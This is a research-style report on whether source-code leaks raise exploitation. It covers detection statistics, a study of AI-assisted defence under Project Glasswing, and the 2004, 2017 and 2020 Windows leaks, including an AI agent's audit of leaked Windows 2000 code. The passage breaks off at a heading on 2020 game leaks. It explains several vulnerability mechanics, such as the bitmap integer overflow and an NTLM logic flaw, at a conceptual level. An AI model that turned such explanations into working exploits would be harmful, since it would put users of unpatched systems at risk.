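Even without these biases, the counts are small enough for chance to hide a real effect. Suppose an investigator knows that a product would have had 10 exploited flaws on average in the year after the leak if its code had stayed secret. The actual number would vary around 10. If attackers exploit flaws independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing exactly k in a year follows the Poisson distribution, e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the expected number.

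If m is 10, the chance of seeing 15 or more exploited flaws is about 8%, and the chance of seeing 16 or more is just under 5%. Under the usual convention, an investigator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and looks only for an increase (a one-sided test). The investigator could therefore report a rise only if the product had at least 16 exploited flaws.

| True expected number after the leak | Chance of seeing 16 or more |
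|---|---|
| 10 (no effect) | 5% |
| 12 | 16% |
| 15 | 43% |
| 20 | 84% |

If the leak raised attacks by a fifth, the test would miss the increase about five times in six, and it would miss even a doubling about one time in six. Finding "no significant increase" after a single leak is therefore weak evidence that secrecy was worthless.

In practice, a rise is harder to detect than this because the investigator doesn't know that the expected number is 10. If the only evidence for it is that the product had 10 exploited flaws the year before, the count has to reach 20 before an equivalent test detects a rise, and uncertainty about the comparison product raises that threshold further. Exploited flaws also come in groups. Charrier and colleagues mention attacks on phones that needed three or more vulnerabilities in a row, so one attacker's project can add at least three to the count. Ten a year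 is also a high figure for a single product. In 2025 Microsoft had 25 zero-days across all its products, Google had 11 and Apple 8, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*, an article on the same data.

Combining several leaks makes a rise easier to detect. With five leaked products and 10 exploited flaws expected in each, the total would have to reach 63, compared with an expected 50, to count as evidence of a rise. The chance of detecting a 50% rise increases from 43% for a single leak to about 93%, though the chance of detecting a 20% rise is still only 37%. Testing many leaks separately is a bad substitute, because with twenty leaks at least one false alarm is likely even if none of them had any effect.

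A large increase is easy to see but may have causes other than the leak. KBY Technologies found that Cisco's entries in the KEV catalogue rose from 7 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. If 7 were expected, 13 would have been enough to pass the test. The increase is therefore good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

### Mosk's study of Project Glasswing

A study of a different event shows how such a rise can be measured. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examined how this access affected the number of flaws the organisations disclosed and the number that attackers exploited. It covered the twelve launch partners, including Microsoft,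 Apple and Google, plus IBM, which joined in May.

The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models at any point. Mosk also used 26 large firms from outside China, but only up to May, because some of them may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June. The equation for disclosures is a version of the percentage method:

log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + month's general level + β × (Glasswing firm after access) + error

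Here N is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products published in a month, and β is the effect of access. Mosk adds 1 because zero has no logarithm. He estimated β at 0.784, which means that disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. This assumes that disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate in both groups. When Mosk tested this assumption, he found no significant difference in the groups' trends in the months before access, and the effect disappeared when he set the launch date a year earlier.

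To measure exploitation, Mosk combined CISA's catalogue with VulnCheck's and took the earliest date on which either had evidence of an attack. He then checked whether that date fell within one, two or three months of the flaw's publication. Without these fixed windows, recent flaws would look safer than they are, because attackers have had less time to exploit them.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Relative to the 26 other firms, the one-month fall was not statistically significant, but the share exploited within three months fell by about two thirds, from 1.9%.

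The share of flaws that attackers exploited fell sharply, but the number did not change. The Glasswing firms had about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The share fell because the firms were publishing many more flaws that attackers weren't using. It could mislead anyone studying a leak in the same way, so the number of exploited flaws is the safer measure. Suppose attackers exploited 10 of a product's 500 published flaws before a leak. Suppose the maker then searched the code and published what it found, and attackers exploited 20 of 2,000. The number of exploited flaws would have doubled, even though the share halved.

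The rarity of the events limits the study. Mosk says the counts would have revealed a doubling of attacks on these firms, but could hide a smaller rise or fall. He regards the fall in the exploited share as only suggestive. Catalogues also record attacks on Chinese products much later. For flaws published before the launch, the first evidence of exploitation typically appeared 175 days after publication for Chinese products, compared with the day of publication for the Glasswing firms. As a result, only eight exploited Chinese flaws fell within the three-month window in the main sample, against 59 for the Glasswing firms. The Glasswing firms' own teams did some of the detection. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those three months, so an effect on zero-days might take longer to appear.

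Another problem is that a study of a leak would usually have only one treated product, whereas Mosk had 13 firms. One solution is to repeat the calculation for dozens of products whose code did not leak, as if each had leaked on the day of the real leak. If many of them show a rise as large as the leaked product's, the leak probably did not cause that rise. Another solution is to compare flaws within the leaked product, since several leaks exposed only part of the code. If the leak helped attackers, exploitation should rise more in the exposed parts than in the rest. This comparison would remove many of the biases that affect a whole product, but someone would have to match each exploited flaw to the file that contained it, and often only the maker can do that.

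### AI-discovered flaws in 2026

Leaks in 2026 are especially hard to study because AI models have also been finding large numbers of flaws. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly security release contained about 100 vulnerability advisories before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. By mid-November, more than 100,000 CVEs had been published that year (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). If Microsoft's source code had leaked that summer, a simple count of published flaws would have greatly exaggerated the leak's effect.

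Exploitation has risen much less than the number of CVEs. When Dontje wrote, attackers had exploited three of September's 975 Microsoft flaws. CVEs had more than doubled in a year, while known exploited flaws were up by 37%. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to the news report *Google* (Greig, 2026). They attributed the increase more to faster attacks on known flaws than to new zero-days, and thought attackers might be using AI to work out exploits from patches. A before-and-after comparison would overestimate the effect of a 2026 leak because it would include part of this general rise.

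A comparison product may not solve this problem, since AI has not affected all products equally. Anthropic and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, both had Mythos in the spring, when Claude Code leaked and intruders copied GitHub's repositories. If the model helped them remove flaws faster than the maker of the comparison product could, the estimated effect of the leak would be too low. Outside researchers may also turn their attention to the comparison product. Mosk found that those who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Attackers can learn from those reports, and any extra exploitation of the comparison product would lower the estimate further. A result from 2026 would also be a poor guide to how much protection secrecy gave in 2004, because AI models are making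 binaries easier to study.

### What researchers have measured so far

No published study seems to have measured the exploitation of a commercial product before and after its source code leaked. The closest study concerns Zeus, a kit criminals used to steal from online bank accounts, whose source code leaked in 2011. In *Why Them?*, Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues (2014) examined about 11,000 files of instructions that attackers had sent to infected computers between 2009 and early 2013, and asked whether the leak had increased attacks.

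Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues found no sign that the leak had increased attacks. Attackers kept trying new targets, but the number of websites under attack in any month averaged around 600 and seemed to have a ceiling, which stayed the same after the leak. The researchers suggest that something other than software was limiting the criminals, such as a shortage of people willing to move stolen money through their own accounts. If that is right, attacks may not rise after a leak even when it makes them cheaper to prepare.

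The study is only indirect evidence about leaked products. Zeus was a tool for attacking other systems, so anyone who got the code could use it without finding a flaw first. The study had no comparison group, and Microsoft and others were shutting down Zeus networks during the same period. The data also contained few of the newer variants of Zeus, so attacks by criminals who built on the leaked code may be missing. The shutdowns and the missing attacks would both make the leak look less harmful than it was.

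Barth, Li and colleagues (2011), in *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, measured users' exposure to attack instead of counting attacks. They studied the browser Firefox, whose programmers put security fixes in a public repository before users received them. They trained a program to use details such as a change's author and size to guess whether it was a security fix. They then measured how many changes an attacker would have to read before finding a fix, and how many extra days users would be exposed. An attacker who read the two most suspicious changes each day would have added 148 days of exposure over a 229-day period.

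Researchers could test the effect of a leak by giving one group of testers the source code and another only the binary, then comparing how long each group takes to find a flaw. This would measure Anderson's λ directly, with as large a sample as the budget allowed. It would show how much easier the leak had made an attack, but not whether any attacker had used the leaked code.

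## The 2004 leak of Windows 2000 and Windows NT code

On 12 February 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 were circulating on the internet. Within days, an anonymous reader of the code disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer 5 browser, and within about three months criminals were exploiting it. The link between the leak and the attacks is unusually well documented because the reader named the file containing the mistake.

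### What leaked and where it came from

The code came in two archives. The Windows 2000 archive held 30,915 files and 13.5 million lines of code, according to eWeek's *Windows Crown Jewels Leaked to the Web?*. It included networking code, parts of the desktop and some of Internet Explorer 5. eWeek also reported that the files dated from July 2000 and matched Service Pack 1, the first bundle of fixes for Windows 2000. The other archive held Windows NT 4.0. Russ Cooper, who ran the NTBugtraq mailing list, told Fontana (2004), in *Source code leak linked to Microsoft partner*, that its more than 27,000 files included all of Service Pack 3 but not Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had released several more service packs by the time of the leak.

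Microsoft said that about 15% of the Windows source code had leaked. Valdis Kletnieks (2004), writing on the Full Disclosure mailing list, thought the share was larger, because he had seen figures of 12.5 million leaked lines and about 45 million for Windows 2000 as a whole, which would make it 28%. *Source Code Leak Raises Issues* (Cherry, 2004) reports that Microsoft also said nobody could build a running copy of Windows from the leaked code. This limitation matters to someone who wants to pirate Windows, but an attacker needs only the files that contain a flaw. Kletnieks added that having this much of the code makes it easier to guess how the rest works.

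A stray file in the Windows 2000 archive pointed to the source of the leak. Unix and Linux systems can save a crashed program's memory in a file called a core dump. In *Windows2000 who relase the code?* (2004), a contributor called bladi reported that the stray file was a core dump from a text editor that had crashed in August 2001 while someone was editing Windows code. It contained Mainsoft's name and an email address at the company. Mainsoft had licensed Windows source code from Microsoft since 1994 for MainWin, a product that turns Windows applications into Unix ones.

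The evidence that the leaked code was Mainsoft's copy is good but not conclusive. Cooper found three references to Mainsoft in the Windows 2000 code and none in the NT code, and warned that someone could have planted them. Mainsoft said it was cooperating with investigators but would not confirm that the code was its copy. Microsoft (2004) said the leak had not come from a breach of its network or from the schemes that let some customers and governments read its code.

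If the core dump is genuine, the copy left Mainsoft after August 2001. Other people could then have read the code privately and used it in attacks for up to two and a half years before the public leak.

### The Internet Explorer flaw

Experts immediately disagreed about the leak's likely effects. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the Washington Post that a leak of any portion of the code ["could dramatically increase the probability"](Paller's comment) of new zero-days.

 

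Ken Dunham of the security company iDefense expected many more Windows flaws that year, according to eWeek's *First Fallout from Code Leak Hits the Web* (2004). Cooper expected little change, because people had been attacking NT for years and he doubted that anyone would get through 27,000 files. Microsoft said that attackers already had such good tools that the partial leak gave them "limited incremental ability" to find new flaws, according to BetaNews' *First Exploit Surfaces from Leaked Windows Code*.

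An anonymous contributor to Full Disclosure, gta (2004), reported the first flaw on 14 February. The post included a few lines from imgbmp.cxx, which Internet Explorer used to display bitmap (BMP) images, and an image that demonstrated the flaw.

A bitmap file begins with a header that gives the position of the picture data. Internet Explorer 5 reached that position by reading and discarding the bytes before it, at most 1,024 at a time, because it had set aside room for only 1,024. But it stored the remaining distance as a signed integer, which can be negative. A distance too large for that type came out negative, an error called an integer overflow. Since a negative number is less than 1,024, the limit had no effect. The browser then read more data than it had room for and overwrote neighbouring memory with the contents of the image, which is called a buffer overflow. An attacker could use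 this to run a program on the computer of anyone who viewed the image.

Two days later, Thor Larholm, a researcher at PivX Solutions, confirmed on the Bugtraq mailing list that the image crashed three builds of Internet Explorer 5.01, one of which Microsoft still supported. When Microsoft (2004) eventually issued a patch, it rated the flaw critical for versions 5.01, 5.5 and the original version 6. Only later releases, starting with version 6 Service Pack 1, were unaffected, so the anonymous poster had been only partly right that version 6 was safe.

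Microsoft replied that it had already found the flaw and fixed it in that service pack, which came out in August 2002. The upgrade was free, but more than a quarter of web users still had version 5 or 5.5, according to figures BetaNews quoted. Microsoft had known about a serious flaw for about 18 months without patching the older versions. Critics of secrecy can say it let Microsoft leave these customers exposed, and its defenders can answer that there were no known attacks during those 18 months, even though an attacker could have noticed the change by comparing the old and new binaries.

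### From publication to attack

Three days after the post, Kaspersky's *Computer Underground Pounds Windows Source Codes* (2004) warned that malicious programs using the flaw were likely, though the company had not yet seen any. Kaspersky reported the first in May, in *Beware! BMP files may contain a new virus* (2004). Someone had mass-mailed infected bitmap images. Viewing one installed a spying program that collected email addresses and could turn the computer into a relay for other people's traffic. The attack worked only on the Russian version of Windows 2000.

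These attacks are close to the best possible evidence that secrecy had been protecting people, because criminals attacked victims through a flaw that someone said they had found by reading the leaked code. The attackers probably didn't need the code themselves, because the February post included a working demonstration. Microsoft had not yet patched Internet Explorer 5, so the flaw was a zero-day for people still using that version, although it was already public.

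The attack seems to have done limited harm. A year later, *Trojan-Downloader.Win32.BMPAgent.a is a year old*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, said the program had never become widespread. Its restriction to Russian Windows 2000 is a more likely reason that it spread so little at first than Microsoft's patch, which the article gave as the main reason. The program had been circulating for 11 weeks when Microsoft released the patch on 30 July. That was five and a half months after CERT/CC had notified the company, according to the dates in *Microsoft Internet Explorer contains an integer overflow* (Dougherty, 2004). The Securelist article mistakenly put the patch three months after the flaw's discovery.

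The July patch also shows how easy it is to exaggerate the leak's effect. Microsoft released it outside the usual monthly schedule to fix three critical flaws in Internet Explorer. Bekker (2004), in *Cumulative Patch Ships for 3 Critical IE Flaws*, linked the urgency to Download.Ject, a June attack in which intruders took over web servers and used them to infect visitors. Download.Ject relied on a different flaw from the bitmap one. Microsoft's bulletin lists Internet Explorer 5.01, the version closest to the leaked code, as free of that flaw, so the attackers are unlikely to have found it in the leak. The third flaw has an identifier from 2003, before the leak. Counting critical browser flaws after February would give three, but the leak can account for only the bitmap flaw.

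No other flaw from that period seems to have as clear a link to the leaked code. Dunham's prediction of many more flaws was therefore wrong as far as public records show, though those records would not include flaws that people found in the code and kept quiet about. Attackers could also move quickly without a leak. The Register's *Windows source code exploit released* reported that researchers had just written an exploit for a separate critical Windows flaw, days after that flaw made headlines. The article treated the bitmap exploit as notable mainly for how someone had found it, since exploits for Internet Explorer were common.

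### The audit of 2026

The leaked code was about three and a half years old in 2004, which BetaNews suggested might help Microsoft limit the damage. But Microsoft built later versions of Windows on the same foundations, so some old flaws could have survived. In May 2026 the security researcher Matt Suiche published an audit of the leaked Windows 2000 code that an AI agent had carried out and written up (Suiche, 2026, *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025*). The agent searched selected parts of the code, including the kernel (the core of the operating system), and compared its findings with public vulnerability records.

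It recorded 45 candidate flaws and said that 11 of them reached its threshold of 8 out of 10 for confidence. It matched four to flaws that Microsoft had patched:

| Part of Windows | Patched | Years after release | Time after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNMP, a service for managing machines over a network | Dec 2006 | 6 | Nearly 3 years |
| NTVDM, which runs old DOS programs | Aug 2013 | 13 | 9½ years |
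| NTLM, a login protocol | Jan 2023 | 23 | Nearly 19 years |
| NTFS, the file system | Mar 2025 | 25 | 21 years |

The SNMP flaw shows what source code can reveal. A comment dated March 1998 records that a programmer had removed a check on the length of incoming data. The comment was not in the binary, but after February 2004 anyone with the leaked code could read it. The flaw let an attacker corrupt a server's memory over the network without logging in. Suiche credits its discovery to Kostya Kortchinsky and Clement Seguy, and does not suggest that they used the leak.

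For the NTVDM flaw, the binary was more useful than the leaked source. The leak lacked a file that defined an important data structure, so the agent could not tell how much control the flaw would give an attacker. Two Google researchers had found the flaw by running a testing tool on the binary, which contained everything they needed.

These matches do not show that attackers used the leak to find the flaws. The agent compared the code with 25 years of published research, so it could recognise mistakes that others had already described. An attacker in 2004 would have had to pick out the same lines without knowing that they mattered. The post calls the work retrospective and says the agent did not discover the flaws.

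The confidence scores suggest how hard that would have been. The post says that all four matches were among the 11 findings that scored at least 8, but elsewhere it scores three of them at 6. An auditor using that threshold without a list of later patches would have discarded those three. Most of the other candidates came to nothing, including twelve false alarms and six mistakes in code that Microsoft never built into Windows 2000.

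The most striking match, with the NTFS flaw CVE-2025-24993, is less certain than it looks. The audit takes its account of the flaw from *Buried in the Log. Exploiting a 20 years old NTFS Vulnerability*, by PT SWARM, a research team at the company Positive Technologies. That source explains a different flaw in the same part of NTFS, CVE-2025-49689, and mentions CVE-2025-24993 only as one that attackers had used. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday* (2025) confirms that attackers exploited CVE-2025-24993 before Microsoft fixed it. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on the day of the patch, according to its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-24993* (2025).

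The audit also credits four PT SWARM researchers with finding CVE-2025-24993 and dates their article to March 2025. But the team's notice, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, appeared in July and credits Sergey Tarasov with finding CVE-2025-49689. The agent may still be right that the leaked code contains the flaw attackers exploited, but its main source does not establish this.

Even if the match is correct, the attackers had other ways to find the flaw. PT SWARM's article analyses decompiled code from Windows 11, so a skilled researcher could evidently study this part of Windows without the source. Nobody has said publicly how the attackers found it.

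Seven of the agent's 11 confident findings match no published flaw. Suiche withheld the details because neither he nor the agent had checked whether the mistakes are still in current versions of Windows. If some are, attackers could still learn something useful from the leak after 22 years, and design knowledge would go out of date much more slowly than owners of leaked code tend to hope.

### The Windows Research Kernel

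Suiche's post also describes a researcher who did find new flaws by reading Microsoft's source code. According to Suiche, Meysam Firozi, known as R00tkitSMM, found CVE-2016-0040 and CVE-2016-0087 by reading the Windows Research Kernel, a version of the kernel's source code from about the time of Windows Server 2003. Both flaws were in the part of the kernel that handles management notifications, and Microsoft patched them in 2016. Firozi's *CVE-2016-0040 PoC* explains that the first flaw affected Windows Vista, Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008, so the mistake had survived into later versions of Windows.

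Suiche calls this code leaked, but Microsoft had released it to universities in 2006 for teaching and research. Copies later appeared on public sites, including the GitHub page Suiche links to. Because thousands of people could have read the code with permission, the case is weak evidence about what happens when an owner suddenly loses control of secret code. It is better evidence that access to source code helps people find flaws.

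It also shows how long that can take, since about ten years passed between the release and the patches. CISA lists CVE-2016-0040 as exploited in the wild, but Firozi had published a demonstration exploit, so attackers could have used the flaw without reading the source code.

### What each view can claim

One documented case from the leak supports the view that secrecy slows attackers. A reader of the code published a flaw, and criminals used it. The case also contradicts Microsoft's 2022 statement that viewing source code does not increase risk. Microsoft's 2004 position, that the leak would help attackers only a little, fits the record much better.

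Hoepman and Jacobs expected a short rise in exposure followed by improvement, and the appearance of a single exploit within days is consistent with that. Publication also pressured Microsoft to patch versions it had neglected since 2002. But Microsoft posted alerts on file-sharing networks and warned people who had downloaded the code that they were breaking the law, and such warnings discourage honest researchers more than criminals.

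Reports from the time do not mention any keys or passwords in the leaked archives, so the leak gives little direct support to the view that these cause most of the harm. It is therefore a fairly good test of how much harm comes from exposing a program's design alone, and the known damage was small.

That result may have depended on how much work it took to read the code. Cooper stayed calm mainly because he thought nobody would finish reading 27,000 files. In 2026 an AI agent was able to search large parts of the Windows 2000 archive and sort dozens of candidates, although it made mistakes and had later research to guide it. After a similar leak today, attackers could read far more of the code than they could in 2004.

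## The 2020 leak of Windows XP code

On 24 September 2020, someone using the name billgates3 posted a 43 GB collection of Microsoft source code on the message board 4chan. It included Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, the successors to the Windows 2000 code that leaked in 2004. Several security companies expected attackers to find new flaws in the code and use them against old machines that no longer received patches and against Windows 10. Nobody seems to have publicly traced a vulnerability, an exploit or an attack to this leak.

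### What the collection contained

In an article republished by Stuff, two academics at Edith Cowan University list twelve systems in the collection, including MS-DOS, Windows NT and several versions for embedded devices. The XP code was Service Pack 1, which dates from 2002. The security company Sophos noted from a screenshot that an archive labelled NT 5 was 2.36 GB. This archive probably held XP and Server 2003 together with Windows 2000. The separate Windows 2000 archive was only 122 MB.

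Microsoft said only that it was investigating, according to Windows Central's *Alleged Windows XP source code leaked, spread on 4chan*, so other people had to work out whether the code was real. Cimpanu reported in *Windows XP leak confirmed after user compiles the leaked code* that current and former Microsoft engineers had looked over parts of it and thought it authentic but incomplete. An American IT technician known as NTDEV then compiled the leaked code for XP and Windows Server 2003. The kernel built easily, and the XP programs NTDEV tried seemed identical to the ones Microsoft had sold. Both systems lacked Winlogon, the program that handles logging in, and XP also lacked many drivers. NTDEV still got a working installation of Server 2003 by substituting the missing files. Endicott reported in *Windows XP leaked code compiled into working OS to prove authenticity* that Microsoft used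 a copyright claim to have the videos of this work taken down.

Readers of the 2004 leak could not build a running copy of Windows from it. Someone who can build most of the system can find flaws more easily, by adding diagnostic messages to a component, feeding it malformed data and watching where it fails.

Much of the collection was not new. It included the Windows NT 3.5 and Xbox code that had appeared online in May 2020, according to Windows Central, and some Windows 10 components from 2017, according to The Hacker News. Security Affairs reported that the leaker claimed to have gathered the files over several months and said hackers had been passing Microsoft's code around for years. Sophos had heard similar rumours and thought a lone hacker was unlikely to have suddenly taken all these files from Microsoft. Some governments also had permission to read Windows code under Microsoft's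 Government Security Program, according to The Hacker News (2020).

The XP files also contained signing keys for NetMeeting, an old Microsoft program for video calls. Someone who holds a signing key can forge credentials that a program will accept as genuine. But Microsoft had dropped NetMeeting from Windows starting with Vista, so the keys were of little use to attackers. No one seems to have reported any misuse of them.

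### What security firms predicted

Palo Alto Networks' *Windows XP, Server 2003 Source Code Leak Leaves IoT, OT Devices Vulnerable* gave the most detailed warning about old machines. Microsoft had ended support for XP in 2014 and for Server 2003 in 2015, so a new flaw in either would normally go unpatched. In a survey of devices at US organisations in 2018 and 2019, the company had found XP on 11% of medical imaging devices, and XP or Server 2003 on 21% of X-ray machines. At one hospital, a CT scanner running XP shared a network segment with MRI machines and drug dispensers. An attacker who got into the scanner could have reached everything else in the segment, even though the segment looked properly isolated.

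Trend Micro's *Windows XP Source Code Leaked… So What?* also warned about cash machines. The author's contacts in the financial industry estimated that about a quarter of them still ran XP, possibly more than 750,000 machines. The Edith Cowan academics added that banks often have to send someone to each machine to update it.

The other prediction was that attackers would find flaws that newer versions of Windows had inherited. Syxsense's *Windows XP Source Code Leak Could Lead to Disaster* gave the strongest warning, that the old code could help hackers attack any supported version, including Windows 10. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, thought exploit developers were probably already reading the code to look for such flaws. He also said newer versions had protections that would make any such flaws harder to exploit.

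Sophos was less worried. It accepted that commented source code makes serious flaws easier to find, but said experienced bug hunters found them without it, citing the number of Windows flaws patched every month. Engadget's *Windows XP source code leak sheds light on Microsoft's OS history* argued that XP had been vulnerable for years and that the leak was unlikely to make things worse.

Palo Alto Networks recommended its own firewalls as part of the defence, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. But Sophos also sells security products, and it played the danger down. A bigger problem in judging the predictions is that nobody said how many attacks to expect or by when.

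### The record since 2020

Nobody seems to have publicly attributed a vulnerability or an attack to the leaked XP or Server 2003 code. The closest cases are flaws in old parts of Windows that people found by other means, or whose discovery nobody has explained.

Twinkle (2026), the AI agent that audited the leaked Windows 2000 code, linked 24 published flaws to that code, some of them loosely. Five have identifiers from 2023 or 2025, and attackers used at least three of those before Microsoft fixed them. If the XP leak had helped researchers find inherited flaws, a list like this might show it. But the only flaws Twinkle attributes to reading Microsoft's source code are the two from the Windows Research Kernel, which Microsoft patched in 2016.

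Attackers have continued to exploit old Windows code. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday and the Enduring Challenge of Windows’ Backwards Compatibility* (2026) reviews the 25 Microsoft zero-days of 2025 and notes that some are older than the iPhone. In March, Microsoft patched six flaws that attackers were already using, several of them in the code that reads disks. A victim had only to open a malicious virtual disk or plug in a malicious USB stick. In October, Microsoft patched a flaw in a fax modem driver that another company had written almost 30 years earlier.

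Syxsense and Trend Micro were therefore right that inherited code would keep producing exploitable flaws, but it already did before 2020. Rapid7 blames Microsoft's insistence on keeping old software working and does not mention leaked source code. Some of the year's other zero-days were in parts of Windows that did not exist in 2003, such as Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, so the leak can't have exposed their code.

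The record for XP is much less complete. Microsoft doesn't normally investigate whether a new flaw affects a version it has stopped supporting, and CISA lists a flaw only if there is a clear remedy. Attackers could regularly use a flaw that existed only in XP against hospital scanners without it appearing in either organisation's records. The absence of known cases is therefore better evidence about Windows 10 than about the old machines that most worried Palo Alto Networks.

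### Why no wave of attacks appeared

Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Source Code Leaked, Posted to 4chan (Update, It Works)* (2020) suggested that too few people still used XP to make writing new exploits for it worthwhile. By most estimates, XP ran on around 1% of computers, which still meant tens of millions of machines, as Vumetric's *Source Code of Windows XP, Server 2003 Allegedly Leaked* (2020) pointed out. A cash machine or a hospital network is also worth more to a criminal than a home computer. The small number of XP users may therefore explain why criminals who attack computers in bulk ignored the code, but not why those who seek out more valuable targets would.

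The specialists may not have needed to find new flaws. Palo Alto Networks counted 741 published vulnerabilities in XP, 239 of them critical. Microsoft had patched most of these while it still supported XP, so the count exaggerates the danger to a machine with the patches installed. But the obstacles that keep a hospital from replacing XP on a scanner, such as having to take the scanner out of service and retest its software, can also keep the hospital from installing patches. An attacker would try a free, well-tested exploit on an unpatched machine before spending weeks reading source code.

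Researchers could distinguish between these two explanations by putting many decoy XP machines on the internet and installing every available patch on half of them. If attackers have lost interest in XP, few of the decoys should attract attacks written for it. If old exploits are good enough, attackers should break into the unpatched machines often and the patched ones rarely. Repeated break-ins to fully patched machines through unknown flaws would count against both explanations and suggest that someone had been finding new flaws, possibly in the leaked code.

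Neither explanation applies to Windows 10, which had hundreds of millions of users and received patches every month. For Windows 10, the sceptics pointed to newer protections. Sophos explained that before XP's Service Pack 3, almost any stack buffer overflow in a widely used Windows program was enough for a working exploit. The attacker overwrote the address the program would return to after finishing a task, sending it to instructions hidden in the attacker's own data. Later versions of Windows mark memory that holds data so that the processor won't run it as a program. They also load programs at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker doesn't know which address to use.

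If these protections are the reason, Microsoft should have fixed a good many inherited flaws since 2020 that crash a modern machine but don't let anyone take it over. Someone could count them using Microsoft's ratings of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw it patches. But the zero-days of 2025 show that the protections often fail. They also do little against mistakes in a program's logic, such as the NTLM login flaw from Twinkle's audit, which Microsoft patched in 2023. NTLM had a flag meaning that both sides of a login were on the same computer, and Windows accepted it without checking that this was true. The programmers had disabled code that would have caught the error, as anyone with the Windows 2000 source could see.

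The attackers most able to use the code may have had it before September 2020. Any rise in attacks would then have come earlier and been spread over several years. The leaker's remarks and the reused files make this plausible for parts of the collection, but they don't show who had the XP code or when. Copies from before 2020, on seized computers or in archived forum posts, would be much better evidence. Even if some attackers did have the code early, the public release gave it to many people for the first time. Cimpanu put the number of downloaders in the millions. If private circulation explains why no rise in attacks was seen after the release, nearly all of these new readers must have lacked either the skill or the wish to use the code in an attack.

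People may also have used the code without anyone noticing. After the 2004 leak, Thor Larholm, who had confirmed the Internet Explorer flaw, said that people in the underground were making good use of the Windows code but keeping quiet, because Microsoft was pursuing anyone who admitted to having a copy. He expected most of the remaining flaws to end up in private collections of attack tools, according to eWeek's *Leaked Code Still Could Bear Malicious Fruit*. Honest researchers also have reasons to keep quiet. Sophos advised programmers not to look at the XP code, since they might one day have to prove that they hadn't copied it. A researcher who found a flaw by reading the code could easily tell Microsoft that they had found it by studying the binary.

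Undetected use is the hardest explanation to test, because we would expect to see little evidence even if it were true. Some could still turn up. A captured exploit might contain internal names that appear in the leaked source but not in the binary or in the debugging information Microsoft publishes. Notes on how someone found a flaw might emerge from a leaked collection of attack tools or a criminal trial. Microsoft could also check which zero-days since the leak were in the leaked files, and whether exploitation rose more in that code than in equally old code that did not leak. A single match would not prove that an attacker had used the source, since researchers can find old flaws in the binary, as PT SWARM did in NTFS.

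For the old machines, the most likely reason seems to be that older exploits were already available, and that there were few targets. The reason is less clear for Windows 10. Private circulation of the code and the ability to study binaries would both have left the strongest attackers with less to gain from the release, but the public record can't rule out that somebody found a few flaws in the code and used them quietly.

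### The Windows 10 leak of 2017

In June 2017 Microsoft confirmed an earlier, smaller leak of part of the Windows 10 source code. *Windows 10 Source Code Leaked* (Morris, 2017) reports that The Register called it a massive trove, with code for USB and Wi-Fi components as well as unreleased builds of Windows, while The Verge called it relatively minor because Microsoft regularly shared much of the material with its partners. The files came from Beta Archive, a site that collects unfinished and abandoned software, and the site then removed them. Police in England had arrested two men that week on suspicion of hacking Microsoft, but it was unclear whether they were connected to the leak.

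The Windows 10 code leaked in 2017 belonged to a current product with a vast number of users, so attackers had plenty of targets, and any flaw they found was already in Windows 10 rather than only in an older version. Yet no attack seems to have been publicly linked to this code either. The reason may be that little code leaked, or that many outsiders had already read it, but it can't be a lack of targets. Attackers have reason to look for flaws in USB and Wi-Fi code because it handles data from devices and networks they may control, but exploiting such a flaw often requires being physically close to the victim. The 2017 leak therefore weakens the idea that exposing Windows code leads quickly to attacks, but it exposed too little of the system to show what a full leak of a current version would do.

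## Leaked game code and the fear of attacks on players

In a multiplayer game, the program on a player's computer, called the client, connects over the internet to a server, which in many games is run by a stranger. If the client mishandles something it receives, the stranger may be able to run programs on the player's computer, which is called remote code execution. In April 2020, code from two Valve games, *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* (CS:GO) and *Team Fortress 2*, leaked, and players were so afraid of such attacks that several groups shut down their servers.

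Leaked game code can also help people write cheats, such as programs that aim or dodge for a player. Cheats spoil the game for other players but don't harm their computers, so a rise in cheating after a leak is weak evidence that players are in danger.

### Why game clients are exposed

CS:GO had about 21 million players a month, according to *CS:GO* by Neodyme, a team of security researchers. Anyone could set up a server, which could send players maps, 3D models and textures. The client had separate code for reading each kind of file. *Exploring Counter-Strike* (Cutillas and Jacotot, 2024) also describes voice messages, which the server passes from one player to the others, and a built-in web browser that opens a page the server specifies. *Minecraft* has a similar weakness. OtterSec's *Pwning Minecraft* explains that a server can refuse entry to players who won't load its images and sounds.

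Much of the code was also old. CS:GO came out in 2012 but used Valve's 2004 Source engine, which contained parts of the 1996 Quake engine. An engine is software on which a company builds several games, so a flaw in Source could also affect *Team Fortress 2* and many others.

Researchers knew how to attack the Source engine before the 2020 leak. Check Point Research's *Game On* cites a 2017 conference talk on exploiting it remotely. That year One Up Security also reported a flaw that let an attacker kill another player in the game and make the victim's computer load a malicious model of the body. Valve fixed the flaw in its more popular games within a day, according to PC Gamer's *Hackers hijacked PCs using Source Engine kill animation exploit*.

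### The leak of April 2020

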